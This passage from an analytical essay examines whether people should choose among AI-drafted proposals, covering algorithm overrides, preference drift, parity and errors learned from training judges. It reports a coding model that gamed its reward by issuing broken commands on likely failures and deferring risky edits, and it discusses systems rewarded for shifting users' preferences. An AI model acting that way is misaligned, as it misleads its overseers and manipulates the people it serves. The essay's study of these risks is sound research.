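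In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, even though that arrest gave them almost no information about the next defendant.

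These judges had little chance to learn much about a defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The physicians and advisors could ask questions, so their better results may be due as much to those conversations as to better judgment.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misuse good advice without rejecting it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays in an experiment. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also had an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The clinical history included vital signs, lab results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, none of which the AI had. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the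 combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, so their private knowledge was useful. The AI's predictions didn't improve the assessments on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did move toward its predictions, and their assessments got better when the AI was confident but worse when it was uncertain.

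Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came partly from the same image. In the paper's model, the first mistake alone would only make the AI less helpful than it could be, but the second can make a radiologist less accurate with AI than without it.

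The designer could make the second mistake after a client sends her a curt email. Suppose she initially thinks he is equally likely to be angry or not, and that an angry client is twice as likely to write so curtly as one who isn't angry. After reading the email, she should put the chance that he is angry at 67%. If the assistant has read only the same email and then warns her that he sounds angry, she learns little from the warning. If she treats it as fresh evidence of the same strength, she raises her estimate to 80% and may offer a discount he didn't want.

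Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who also sees the AI's prediction. An approval screen always uses this last arrangement, because the person decides after seeing the AI's proposal.

### What more than a hundred experiments found

The X-ray result fits a wider pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

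The average combines opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognizing when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

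The second half of this pattern should worry the designer, because the natural alternative to choosing herself is to let the assistant act alone. If the assistant is generally better than she is at judging which letter will get her paid, these results suggest that her making the final choice will tend to make the outcome worse on average. Her task also resembles those in which people chose from a fixed set of options, where the combination of human and AI did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better, though that gain could be chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

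Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that a typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

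The results were somewhat better with feedback, though the evidence was tentative. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With both, they did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. Explanations may make an answer more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people may need to see some results before they can tell the difference. But none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

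Feedback is also hard to get outside a laboratory. A judge who wrongly detains a defendant never finds out that the defendant would have returned for trial. The designer learns whether a client paid after her gentle letter, but not whether he would have paid more after the firm one.

### What separates good use from bad

The Colorado workers and the stronger judges both had facts that bore directly on the outcome, such as what a caller had just reported or a defendant's addiction. The weaker judges reacted to vivid things that had little bearing on the case in front of them. The designer's promise to an old client is a useful fact because it changes which reply is best and she can explain why, but her vague feeling of being busy is not. Being able to give a reason is only a rough guide, though, since the weaker judges could presumably have given reasons too, and someone with tacit knowledge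 can be right without giving any.

It also seems to help if people know what the machine has already taken into account. The Colorado workers knew that their score covered a family's past and not the current allegation, so they knew what they could add. In their discussion notes, teams with access to the score more often mentioned family structure and how recent events compared with the past. The radiologists couldn't separate their evidence from the AI's as easily, because both had examined the same image. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two settings differ in many other ways. For example, the social workers decided in groups.

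### From risk scores to drafts

The trade-off between useful and needless overrides doesn't depend on how a developer trained the proposer, but the rates of harmful overrides in these studies carry over less well. Angelova and colleagues could call an override a mistake because the law gave the judges a single goal and the court recorded whether defendants met it. The designer has several goals, such as keeping a friend, so if a study counted only payments, some of her deliberate choices would look like errors. The results on judges are a better guide to her predictions, such as whether a firm letter will offend a client, than to what she wants from her business.

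The proposals differ too. A risk score of 17 looks the same whether or not it suits the case, but a letter written by an AI trained to win approval may be persuasive even when it rests on a false assumption. None of these studies measured how well people use private knowledge against that kind of persuasion.

Most of the algorithms in these studies had narrow, fixed inputs, such as nine characteristics, a family's past records or a single image. As assistants gain access to more of what their users know, the designer's position moves away from that of the Colorado workers, who knew what their score left out, and closer to that of the radiologists, who judged the same image as the AI. Before she rejects a draft because a client sounds angry, she needs to know whether the assistant has already allowed for his anger.

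## Preferences that change after training

Suppose the designer's assistant has read every message and heard every call, so it has all the information she has. It can still send the wrong letter if it relies on what she wanted last year. She was short of money then and nearly always picked the draft that demanded full payment, but now she has steady work and would rather keep a client than win an argument over $200.

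Preference drift is a change in what people want between when a developer collects training data and when someone chooses among the proposals. It makes premise 4 false. A proposer trained on past approval offers what would have pleased people at that time, but the selector chooses according to current preferences. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of ways to keep language models up to date, points out that standard preference training assumes a single pass over a fixed set of comparisons. The developer has to rerun the whole process to account for a later change.

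### The value of choosing later

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies someone who picks a menu now and one item from it later. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) explains Kreps's idea with a dinner several months away. If a diner knew what she would want that night, she would judge each menu by its best dish, so she would value a menu of fish and steak exactly as much as the better of the two alone. So if she prefers a menu with both to either single-dish menu, she is acting like someone unsure of her future taste.

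Kreps proved that this holds in general. Suppose there is a finite list of dishes and the diner can rank every possible menu consistently. Suppose also that a longer menu is never worse than a part of it, and that if adding some dishes to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a longer version of that menu brings none either. Then there is always some list of possible future tastes, s, and some number U(b, s) for each dish b under each taste, such that she ranks every menu x by

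V(x) = Σ_s max_{b in x} U(b, s)

For each taste she might turn out to have, the formula takes the value of U for the best dish on the menu, then adds up these values. U already includes the likelihood of each taste.

In January, the designer can either give her assistant a standing instruction for the year or keep choosing letter by letter. As before, option A demands full payment and option B offers to split the difference. She thinks there is a 70% chance that she will still care most about money, which would make A worth 10 to her and B worth 4, and a 30% chance that she will care more about keeping clients, which would make A worth 2 and B worth 9.

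Fixing A now is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 on average, and fixing B is worth only 5.5. If she waits until she knows what she wants, she gets an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7. Keeping the choice open therefore adds 2.1, which is the value of information about her own taste.

Kreps's formula takes the best item under each taste, so it assumes that she will later choose correctly. If she chooses wrongly, she loses 6 if she cares about money and 7 if she cares about clients, or 6.3 on average. If she chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, her gain is 2.1 − 6.3e, which falls to zero when e is one third.

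We also can't learn much from the theorem about what the designer might come to want. Dekel and colleagues show that two completely different lists of future tastes fit the behavior of someone who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones equally well. If the designer insists on seeing several drafts, her assistant can infer that she is unsure of her future preferences, but not which preferences she thinks she might have.

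### How much people's preferences change

Assuming a 30% chance that preferences change favors the argument for choosing later. If the chance of change is p and the chance of a mistake in the later choice is e, the gain from choosing later is 7p − (6 + p)e. When change is rare, even a few mistakes can eliminate that gain.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who, about 22 months earlier, had written a short description of how an AI should behave. Of these people, 92% agreed that their old description still represented their preferences. But when the researchers invited them to edit it until it did, 46.8% changed something. Some only tidied the wording, while others softened a rule or dropped it.

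If we treat the other 8% as the chance of a real change, the designer gains 0.56 by choosing later, but only if she never errs. The gain disappears once she chooses wrongly about 9% of the time. These figures are a rough guide at best, because general principles such as "be honest" probably change more slowly than someone's patience with late-paying clients.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

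Keswani and colleagues tried to find out why their participants changed 6% to 20% of their answers to repeated questions about kidney patients. Each person had completed three to five valid sessions over up to two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, who differed in features such as years on the waiting list and number of children. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them.

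Keswani and colleagues measured stability in two ways. Response stability is how often a person gives her usual answer to a repeated pair. To measure model stability, they fitted a simple formula to each session's answers, estimating how much weight the person gave each feature. They then checked how often the formulas from different sessions agreed on 10,000 new pairs, correcting for chance agreement. If a person's answers vary but her formula stays the same, she is probably wavering over hard cases while applying a steady standard. If the formula changes too, her standard may have changed.

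Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure. On both measures, 147 people were in the more stable half and 153 were in the less stable half. Another 55 had unstable answers but a stable formula, and 49 had the reverse.

The researchers trained a model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on later ones. For the group of 153 people, the error rate rose in three of the four tests as people answered more questions after the model was trained. The rise was smaller for the other groups.

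The measures don't fully separate change from noise. A formula fitted to 60 careless answers will also vary from session to session, and people who were unstable on one measure tended to be unstable on the other. The more consistent participants came to rely more heavily on the features they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues say this could be mental fatigue, which an AI system should ignore, or a preference becoming clearer with practice, which it should follow. They conclude that researchers also need people's reasons, because choices alone can't explain why someone changed. The study covered only days, and its participants were laypeople judging invented patients, so it can't show how far anyone's preferences move in a year.

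When the designer rejects the draft her assistant expected her to pick, who is right depends on why she rejected it. If she has changed her mind, her choice is right. But if she was only tired, the assistant's record of her preferences is a better guide than her choice, just as Goldberg's formulas were more accurate than most of the psychologists whose judgments they modeled.

Suppose she picks against her own standard 10% of the time, and there is a 5% chance that her standard has changed since training. One surprising pick raises the chance of a real change to only 32%. A second in a row raises it to 81%, provided that one slip doesn't make another more likely. If wrongly assuming a change is as bad as missing one, an assistant that sees only her picks should wait for the second before concluding that her standard has changed. But she may already know that it has, and the assistant could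 learn more from a short note such as "I'd rather keep him as a client" than from either pick.

### Retraining the system more often

A developer could try to make premise 4 true again by retraining often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a code-completion model that learns from which suggestions programmers accept, with 1.5 to 2 hours between versions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release an improved version of its coding model Composer as often as every five hours, and few people's taste in code changes much in that time.

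But both systems learn from what users do with live proposals. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) simulated what happens when that feedback stops. It started with ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models, then reversed some users' preferences. A model that had stopped learning scored 0.480 after the reversal, worse than the 0.537 from picking answers at random. Models that kept receiving feedback recovered.

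In the same simulation, discounting all old data equally scored 3 to 10 points lower on a 100-point scale than becoming less certain only where predictions had failed. Someone who starts to want shorter answers usually still wants accurate ones, and a system that discounts all old data equally has to relearn that.

So retraining can replace many choices among proposals during use, but it needs some people to keep choosing or at least complaining. A complaint comes too late to change the letter that prompted it. If most of the feedback comes from people other than the designer, retraining follows changes in their preferences, which may not match changes in the designer's.

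Even an assistant that learns from a single user will lag behind while her preferences keep changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models an assistant that closes a fraction λ of the gap between its picture of a user's values and her actual values at every step. If her values move at a steady speed v, the gap settles at v/λ, where the assistant's picture moves as fast as her values do. For example, if her values shift by 2 points a week and the assistant closes a quarter of the gap each week, it ends up 8 points behind. If it closes half of the gap, it ends up 4 points behind, but it also reacts more to her careless choices.

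A small gap may never change which letter is best. In the January example, an assistant that judged her current taste correctly 90% of the time would achieve 9.07 without asking her. Letting her choose would improve on that only if she erred less than 10% of the time. Frequent retraining therefore considerably weakens the argument from drift when preferences change slowly. It helps least after a sudden change, when the assistant has no recent choices to learn from.

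Retraining on users' reactions also rewards a system for getting good reactions by any means. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues found that Composer had learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands instead of counting them as failures. It had also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. The developers noticed both problems and corrected the rewards. They would find it harder to notice a system that earned approval by changing what its users liked.

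### When the system causes the change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first and rates the experience at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates the same material at +100 each time. If the system's goal is to maximize the sum of the ratings he gives at each moment, influencing him becomes worthwhile from the third step. Bob's live choices then accurately express his current preferences, but the system created those preferences.

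Training on a fixed record of Bob's preferences has a different problem. If the developer records them after his conversion, the system will work to keep him a conspiracy theorist, even if he later starts to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining may not fix this, because Bob may say he likes things as they are each time the developer asks.

There is now experimental evidence that using AI can change what people want from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people shared an emotional experience in a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or a human stranger. They first said which they would prefer, and were then assigned a partner at random. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift also appeared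 among people who had originally wanted a human.

The researchers then worked with OpenAI on a study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal topics, but barely changed among those assigned to non-personal ones.

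The study measured stated preferences and did not track whom participants turned to later. The change may also have been reasonable, since people in the five-minute experiments found the AI more supportive than they had expected, which is a good reason to choose it again. The study is evidence that use changes preferences, but not that developers' training rewards systems for changing them.

Influence also does not always favor what training selects for. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) suggests that systems that seek a relationship with the user are most appealing in a single interaction, which is when developers usually collect preferences. Over time, users can grow to like systems that are more functional.

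A system can also affect preferences without any incentive to do so. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that someone's repeated selection of the same kind of content may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both. If the designer sees three polite apologies every morning, she may start to see apologizing as normal, and her picks will then teach the assistant to write more apologies.

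The model by Tomašev and colleagues shows how this could slow her down. Changing conditions pull a user's values in a new direction, while her assistant pulls them back toward its record of her past. With the paper's default settings, her values at steady state lag twice as far behind the changing conditions as they would without the assistant's pull. She wouldn't notice this from the quality of the assistant's predictions, because the gap between her values and its picture of them stays the same however strong the pull is. This result comes from equations, and nobody has measured the strength of the pull in real users.

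One response is to rely on the designer's preferences from before the influence began. That would protect Bob, but it would discard everything she has learned since. Taking away her live choice while the assistant keeps learning from her recent behavior wouldn't help, because that behavior already reflects the influence.

A better test compares the designer's preferences with those she would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues define influence by this comparison. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may move a person's preferences from such a baseline, both in a single step and in total. The baseline is hard to observe for any one person, but the designer could estimate it roughly by occasionally writing a letter before she looks at the drafts. If she still asks for full payment in her own letters but keeps approving drafts that apologize,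 the drafts may be influencing her.

A limit on influence would also restrict good influence, such as teaching. Carroll and colleagues consider allowing influence only when every version of the person, before and after, would prefer it to having no system. Bob's conversion fails that test because his original self objects. But the test can be so strict that it prevents a system from acting at all.

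### Whether the later preference should win

The designer's newer preference may deserve no more authority than her old one, even if her assistant did not influence the change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, it breaks the promise she asked it to make.

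Alice also violates one of Kreps's conditions, because she prefers a menu without the burger to a longer one that includes it. Dekel and colleagues drop that condition for most of their analysis. They note that people may want to avoid temptation, may gain a strategic advantage by committing themselves, or may find long menus hard to think through.

Following the earlier preference can be just as bad. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that serves his first preference makes him miserable, and one that goes by how he would feel afterward never helps him with what he most wants. They compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count and find a serious weakness in each.

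Tomašev and colleagues cite two philosophers on this problem. L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences transform both what people know and who they are, so tying someone to her current values may cut her off from such changes. Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that a person should choose by a weighted total of what her past, present and future selves value.

To apply Pettigrew's proposal to the January example without the complication of future selves, suppose the designer has come to care more about clients. Her past self valued A at 10 and B at 4, and her present self values A at 2 and B at 9. If the past self has weight w and the present self has the rest, A scores 2 + 8w and B scores 9 − 5w. B, her live choice, wins unless the past self gets more than about 54% of the weight, so it wins even with equal weights. However, the calculation assumes that the two selves' numbers are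 on the same scale, and it doesn't settle what the weights should be.

For most letters, there is good reason to give the designer's past self little weight. Her present and future selves will have to live with the client's reaction, while her past self has nothing left to gain. Her earlier approvals were also choices about earlier letters, and she never meant them as instructions for this one.

It is different if the user made a rule for exactly this situation. Suppose she told the assistant in January never to offer discounts, because she gives in whenever a client complains. In June, a client complains and she wants to offer him a discount. She may have changed her mind about discounts, or this may be the weakness she was guarding against. The assistant could let her lift the rule, but only from the next day. If she still wants to lift it the next morning, she has probably changed her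 mind.

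## Choices that settle what the person wants

In the cases so far, the designer had a preference, sometimes a new one, that her assistant could get right or wrong. Premise 5 assumes that she always has one before she chooses, so her choice only reports it. The premise is false if she sometimes has no preference until she chooses.

Suppose she gets two offers in the same week and has time for only one. A museum offers $8,000 for an exhibition design, and a software company offers $12,000 for a new website, which is less interesting work. Her assistant drafts two letters, each accepting one job and declining the other. She knows what both jobs involve and still prefers neither.

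### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, offers an account of such cases, which she later applied to AI. Her argument has four steps:

1. Some options are on a par, meaning that people can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.
2. The reasons for each option then don't settle which one to choose.
3. A person can settle the matter by committing to one of them.
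4. A machine that makes choices for people should therefore recognize these cases and hand them to a person.

Chang supports the first step with a test. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. She then improves the pie by adding whipped cream, but still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, the cream would have made the pie tastier than the sorbet, so they weren't equal. The designer can run the same test on her offers. She would rather have $12,300 from the software company than $12,000, but the extra $300 doesn't settle which job she prefers.

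The test rules out a tie but not incomparability, where no comparison holds. Chang argues separately against incomparability. If two careers couldn't be compared, people couldn't use reason to choose between them, yet they do, and they sometimes conclude that one career is better for them. She also describes practical differences between the cases, some of them in *Human in the Loop!*, her essay on AI.

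| How the options relate | Would a small improvement to one settle the choice? | What Chang thinks a person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Yes | Pick either |
| Incomparable | Not necessarily | Select one arbitrarily, without guidance from reason |
| One is better, but she can't tell which | Not necessarily | Toss a coin |
| On a par | Not necessarily | Commit to one, or drift into one |

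Critics doubt that the last row is a separate case. One job may be better for the designer even though she can't tell which, and $300 may be too little to outweigh her doubt. Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument* that the test also can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in "better than".

Chang replies that people have authority over some questions, such as which dessert tastes better to them now, so they can't be missing a hidden answer. For other questions, she thinks it is enough to be practically certain, the way someone can be sure enough of having turned off the kitchen lights that they don't go back to check. The reply works well for desserts but less well for the two jobs, because the museum might bring the designer ten new clients or none, and the designer has no authority over how many. If the choice is hard only because the designer lacks information,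 a better-informed assistant should make it.

Chang's argument therefore depends on choices that stay hard even when the person knows the relevant facts. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his mother. Even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute and how much she would suffer, he could still have found neither option better. Wang reports that most philosophers in the field agree that such choices exist, though a minority hold that choices are hard only because the person lacks information.

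### Getting a machine to notice

A reward model can't represent parity, because either one score is higher than the other or the two are equal. If the designer's two letters have equal scores, raising one score by 0.1 changes the predicted preference only from 50% to 52%, but an assistant that sends the top-scoring letter will now always send that one. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts people's values, and that doing so at scale produces misaligned AI.

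More records of people's choices won't necessarily help. In Wang's example, someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. That person may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking about it, and the record would be the same in each case. A language model can output the statement that a choice is hard, but Wang regards this as a prediction of how people talk about such choices, not a comparison of the options.

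As a remedy, Wang suggests using several scoring models that weigh the same goals slightly differently. Suppose the museum job scores 9 for interest and 4 for pay, and the software job scores 4 and 8. A model that gives the two goals equal weight ranks the museum job higher, 6.5 to 6. One that gives interest only 40% of the weight ranks the software job higher, 6.4 to 6. If both weightings are reasonable, the conflicting rankings mark the choice as hard. Raising the software job's pay score to 8.2 changes neither ranking, as the small-improvement test requires, while raising it to 10 makes both models rank that job higher. Wang hasn't tested the idea, and someone would still have to decide which weightings are reasonable.

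Chang herself proposes that the machine stop and wait for a person. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, she now leads a project on designing AI systems around parity, with a grant for AI safety research. She also thinks choosing a hairstyle or a toaster oven can be a hard choice in her sense, so an assistant that stopped for every hard choice would save its user little work. Wang points out that a self-driving car that did so would be dangerous.

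Chang holds that the relation between options on a par never makes a coin toss permissible, but she separates this from outside considerations, such as saving time. This distinction leaves room for a compromise. The designer could reasonably let her assistant choose the toaster and ask to see the job offers herself.

### Preferences made at the moment of choice

Psychologists have a different reason to doubt premise 5. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews evidence that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. Slovic quotes a joke in which a baseball umpire says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," and he thinks people's preferences are often like that umpire's calls.

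Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two ways of asking about the same options produce opposite answers. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people played 53 complete games with their own money. The players first chose between the two bets in each pair. One offered a high chance of a modest win, and the other a lower chance of a large win. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average.

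Later, the players saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A random counteroffer determined whether the sale went through, so naming an honest price was the best strategy. In the 484 usable comparisons of favorable bets, players chose the safer bet 229 times. In 185 of those cases, or 81%, they then put a higher price on the riskier one. They chose the riskier bet in the other 255 cases, and put a higher price on the safer one in only 25 of them, or 10%.

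Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that random error can't explain this pattern. They think people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it downward enough, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

Reversals also occur outside gambling. In a road safety study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

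These results are also a problem for premise 1. Suppose the designer would pick the museum job when asked which job she wants, but would put a higher price on the software job. Then what she would choose depends on which question she is asked. An assistant could predict her answer to each question, but it would need some other reason to act on one answer rather than the other.

The experiments are weaker evidence that no preference exists beforehand. Slovic notes that reversals disappeared in some market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have discovered what they already wanted, or just learned to give consistent answers. The designer won't get that practice with an offer that comes only once.

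### Whether something else could make the choice

Even if the designer has no preference yet, her assistant may be able to predict which one she will form. In an earlier experiment by Slovic, people adjusted pairs of options until they found them equally valuable and later chose between them. They tended to choose the option that was better on the more important quality, such as a baseball player's batting average, rather than choosing at random. So premise 5 can be false even if premise 1 is true.

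A defender of Chang can answer that predicting a commitment doesn't make one, just as correctly predicting that two people will marry doesn't marry them. On Chang's account, a person commits by putting herself behind some feature of an option, such as the interest of the museum's work, and this gives her a reason for choosing it that she didn't have before. Bridgers called people the source of information about human values, but if Chang is right, they are sometimes the source of the values too. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's view that machines can never commit in this way.

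The answer is incomplete, because the designer could commit to a choice after it was made for her. If her assistant accepted the museum's offer without asking, she might come to care about the exhibition, as people do about towns and families they never chose. She would have lost only the chance to decide while both jobs were still open. That loss could be serious for a job that fills half her year, but it would hardly matter for most emails.

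Having the choice also doesn't mean the designer will commit. Chang says people can rationally drift instead, as when they become lawyers because it is the safest path or pleases their parents. If the designer sends the top letter just to clear her inbox, she has drifted into a job, and the assistant could have sent the letter for her.

A coin toss would be even quicker. Wang thinks a coin is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not for deciding what Sartre's student should do. A commentary on medical decisions from the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities suggests why. By choosing actively, a person acknowledges the values at stake, such as relieving suffering and supporting life. Wang adds that random selection partly releases people from accountability, because the result no longer depends on anything in them. These are good reasons to commit to an option rather than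 toss a coin, but they don't explain why Chang accepts drifting and not a coin toss, since someone who drifts doesn't take a stand either.

Constructed preferences may also be the easiest to steer. The publisher's description of Lichtenstein and Slovic's book *The Construction of Preference* says people may build preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. The assistant supplies many of the designer's cues. If it introduces the offers as "$12,000 or $8,000", she will probably think more about money than if it describes the exhibition first.

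Slovic discusses the same problem in medicine, drawing on the philosopher Douglas MacLean. Doctors who explain treatments help to construct their patients' preferences, and MacLean argues that they should do so consciously and without dominating the patient, in a longer conversation than usual. That is sensible advice for doctors, but a system trained to win approval may not follow it. Still, taking away the designer's choice wouldn't solve the problem, because the assistant would then have to predict what she would choose under some description of the jobs, and she wouldn't see which description it had used.

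### When the person can't compare the options

The original off-switch game assumes that the person can compare the robot's action with doing nothing, even if she sometimes errs. Benavoli and colleagues also study a person who can't always compare her options. In their running example, a robot has learned her taste in risotto and can make a new recipe, make her usual one or let her decide. If the two recipes' values to her differ by no more than σ, she can't tell them apart and accepts either. Asking her then has two possible payoffs, one for each recipe, both including a small penalty ε for her imprecision.

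Suppose the usual recipe is worth 10 to her and the new one is worth 10.4, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.2. Asking her yields either 10.2 or 9.8. A robot that knows these values does better by making the new recipe without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the robot is certain and the person can't tell the options apart.

An uncertain robot may still have reason to ask. Suppose it thinks the new recipe has a 90% chance of being worth 10.4, a 5% chance of being worth 14 and a 5% chance of being worth 4. Making it without asking is worth 10.26 on average. Asking is worth 10.38 if she takes the new recipe whenever she can't tell the difference, and 10.02 if she keeps the usual one. The paper considers two rules. Under the first, the robot compares the higher figure for asking with 10.26, so it asks, while under the second it uses the lower figure and makes the new recipe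 without asking.

One recipe is better but the person can't taste the difference, so this isn't parity in Chang's sense. Benavoli and colleagues come closer to parity when they give the person several competing measures of value. Their results for that version cover only cases where one of the robot's actions clearly beats another, and otherwise the robot is undecided. They expect a robot that has to learn several measures to be more uncertain and so to ask more often, but they haven't proved it.

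Neither version accounts for the value a person may get from choosing. If deciding for herself added more than 0.6 to whichever recipe she picked, even the robot that knew both values should ask her. Few people care that much about choosing a recipe themselves, but many would care that much about choosing a job.

### Authorship and protection

When the designer commits to the museum, the decision becomes her own, because it follows from what she has chosen to stand for. That is a reason to let her choose even if her assistant would have sent the same letter. But if the two jobs are on a par, neither is worse, so her choice between them doesn't stop a bad proposal.

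Her choice could also let through a harmful concession that every draft contained. All three of her drafts conceded a breach of contract, for example, and she sent the one that read best. If both job letters gave away the rights to ten years of her earlier designs, she could commit wholeheartedly to the museum and still lose those rights.

Authorship and protection can also require people to attend to different decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* argues that whether to delegate a choice depends on its structure and the values involved, not on how much is at stake. By that standard, a person should choose between the two jobs, while an AI system could decide whether to run a command that might delete a company's database, since that choice usually has a clearly better answer. But if the system wrongly ranks running the command as clearly best,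 it won't treat the choice as hard, and nobody will get the chance to refuse.

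## Errors the proposer has learned from its judges

The designer once sent a letter that conceded a breach of contract, because all three drafts contained the concession and she didn't see its legal meaning. Training on approval can make such errors likely, though this one could have been bad luck. If the training judges also found such sentences gracious and missed that meaning, the assistant has learned to write them.

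A shared error is a mistake in human judgment that the proposer has learned in training, so the proposer and its judges both make it. Nobody restricts the designer's choice or hides anything from her. Premise 2 is true because she judges by the standard used in training, but that standard contains mistakes.

### How a judge's mistake reaches the menu

1. Judges compare letters quickly. Most find "I'm sorry I missed our deadline" warm, and few ask whether the contract set a deadline.
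2. The comparisons don't record whether a judge had a good reason, so the reward model gives the apologetic letter a higher score.
3. Training or best-of-n makes high-scoring letters more common. Letters with faults that judges noticed, such as a misspelled name, become rarer.
4. The designer reads the drafts much as the judges did and approves the same sentence.

Suppose that before this training, 20 of every 100 drafts have a fault, obvious in 15 and subtle in 5. The designer notices 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones, so she catches 14 of the 20, or 70%. Training then removes all but one of the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones. Of the six faulty drafts that remain, she catches 1.4 on average, or 23%. She reads as carefully as before, but training has removed most of the faults she was good at catching.

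She is still better off, because 4.6 faulty drafts per hundred now get past her instead of 6. But 9.1 get past her if judges like the subtle fault and training doubles the number of drafts that have it from 5 per hundred to 10.

### When the most appealing draft is the worst

Under the formula, an editor's gain is positive only if her ratings rise with quality. A shared error can make her ratings fall as quality rises among the drafts on a menu.

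Suppose each draft has a one-in-five chance of containing the concession, independently of the others. A letter without it is worth $500 to the designer, and a letter with it costs her $1,000. Because the concession appeals to her, she picks a draft that contains it whenever there is one.

| Drafts on the menu | Chance that she sends the concession | Average value of her pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $200 |
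| 3 | 49% | −$232 |
| 10 | 89% | −$839 |

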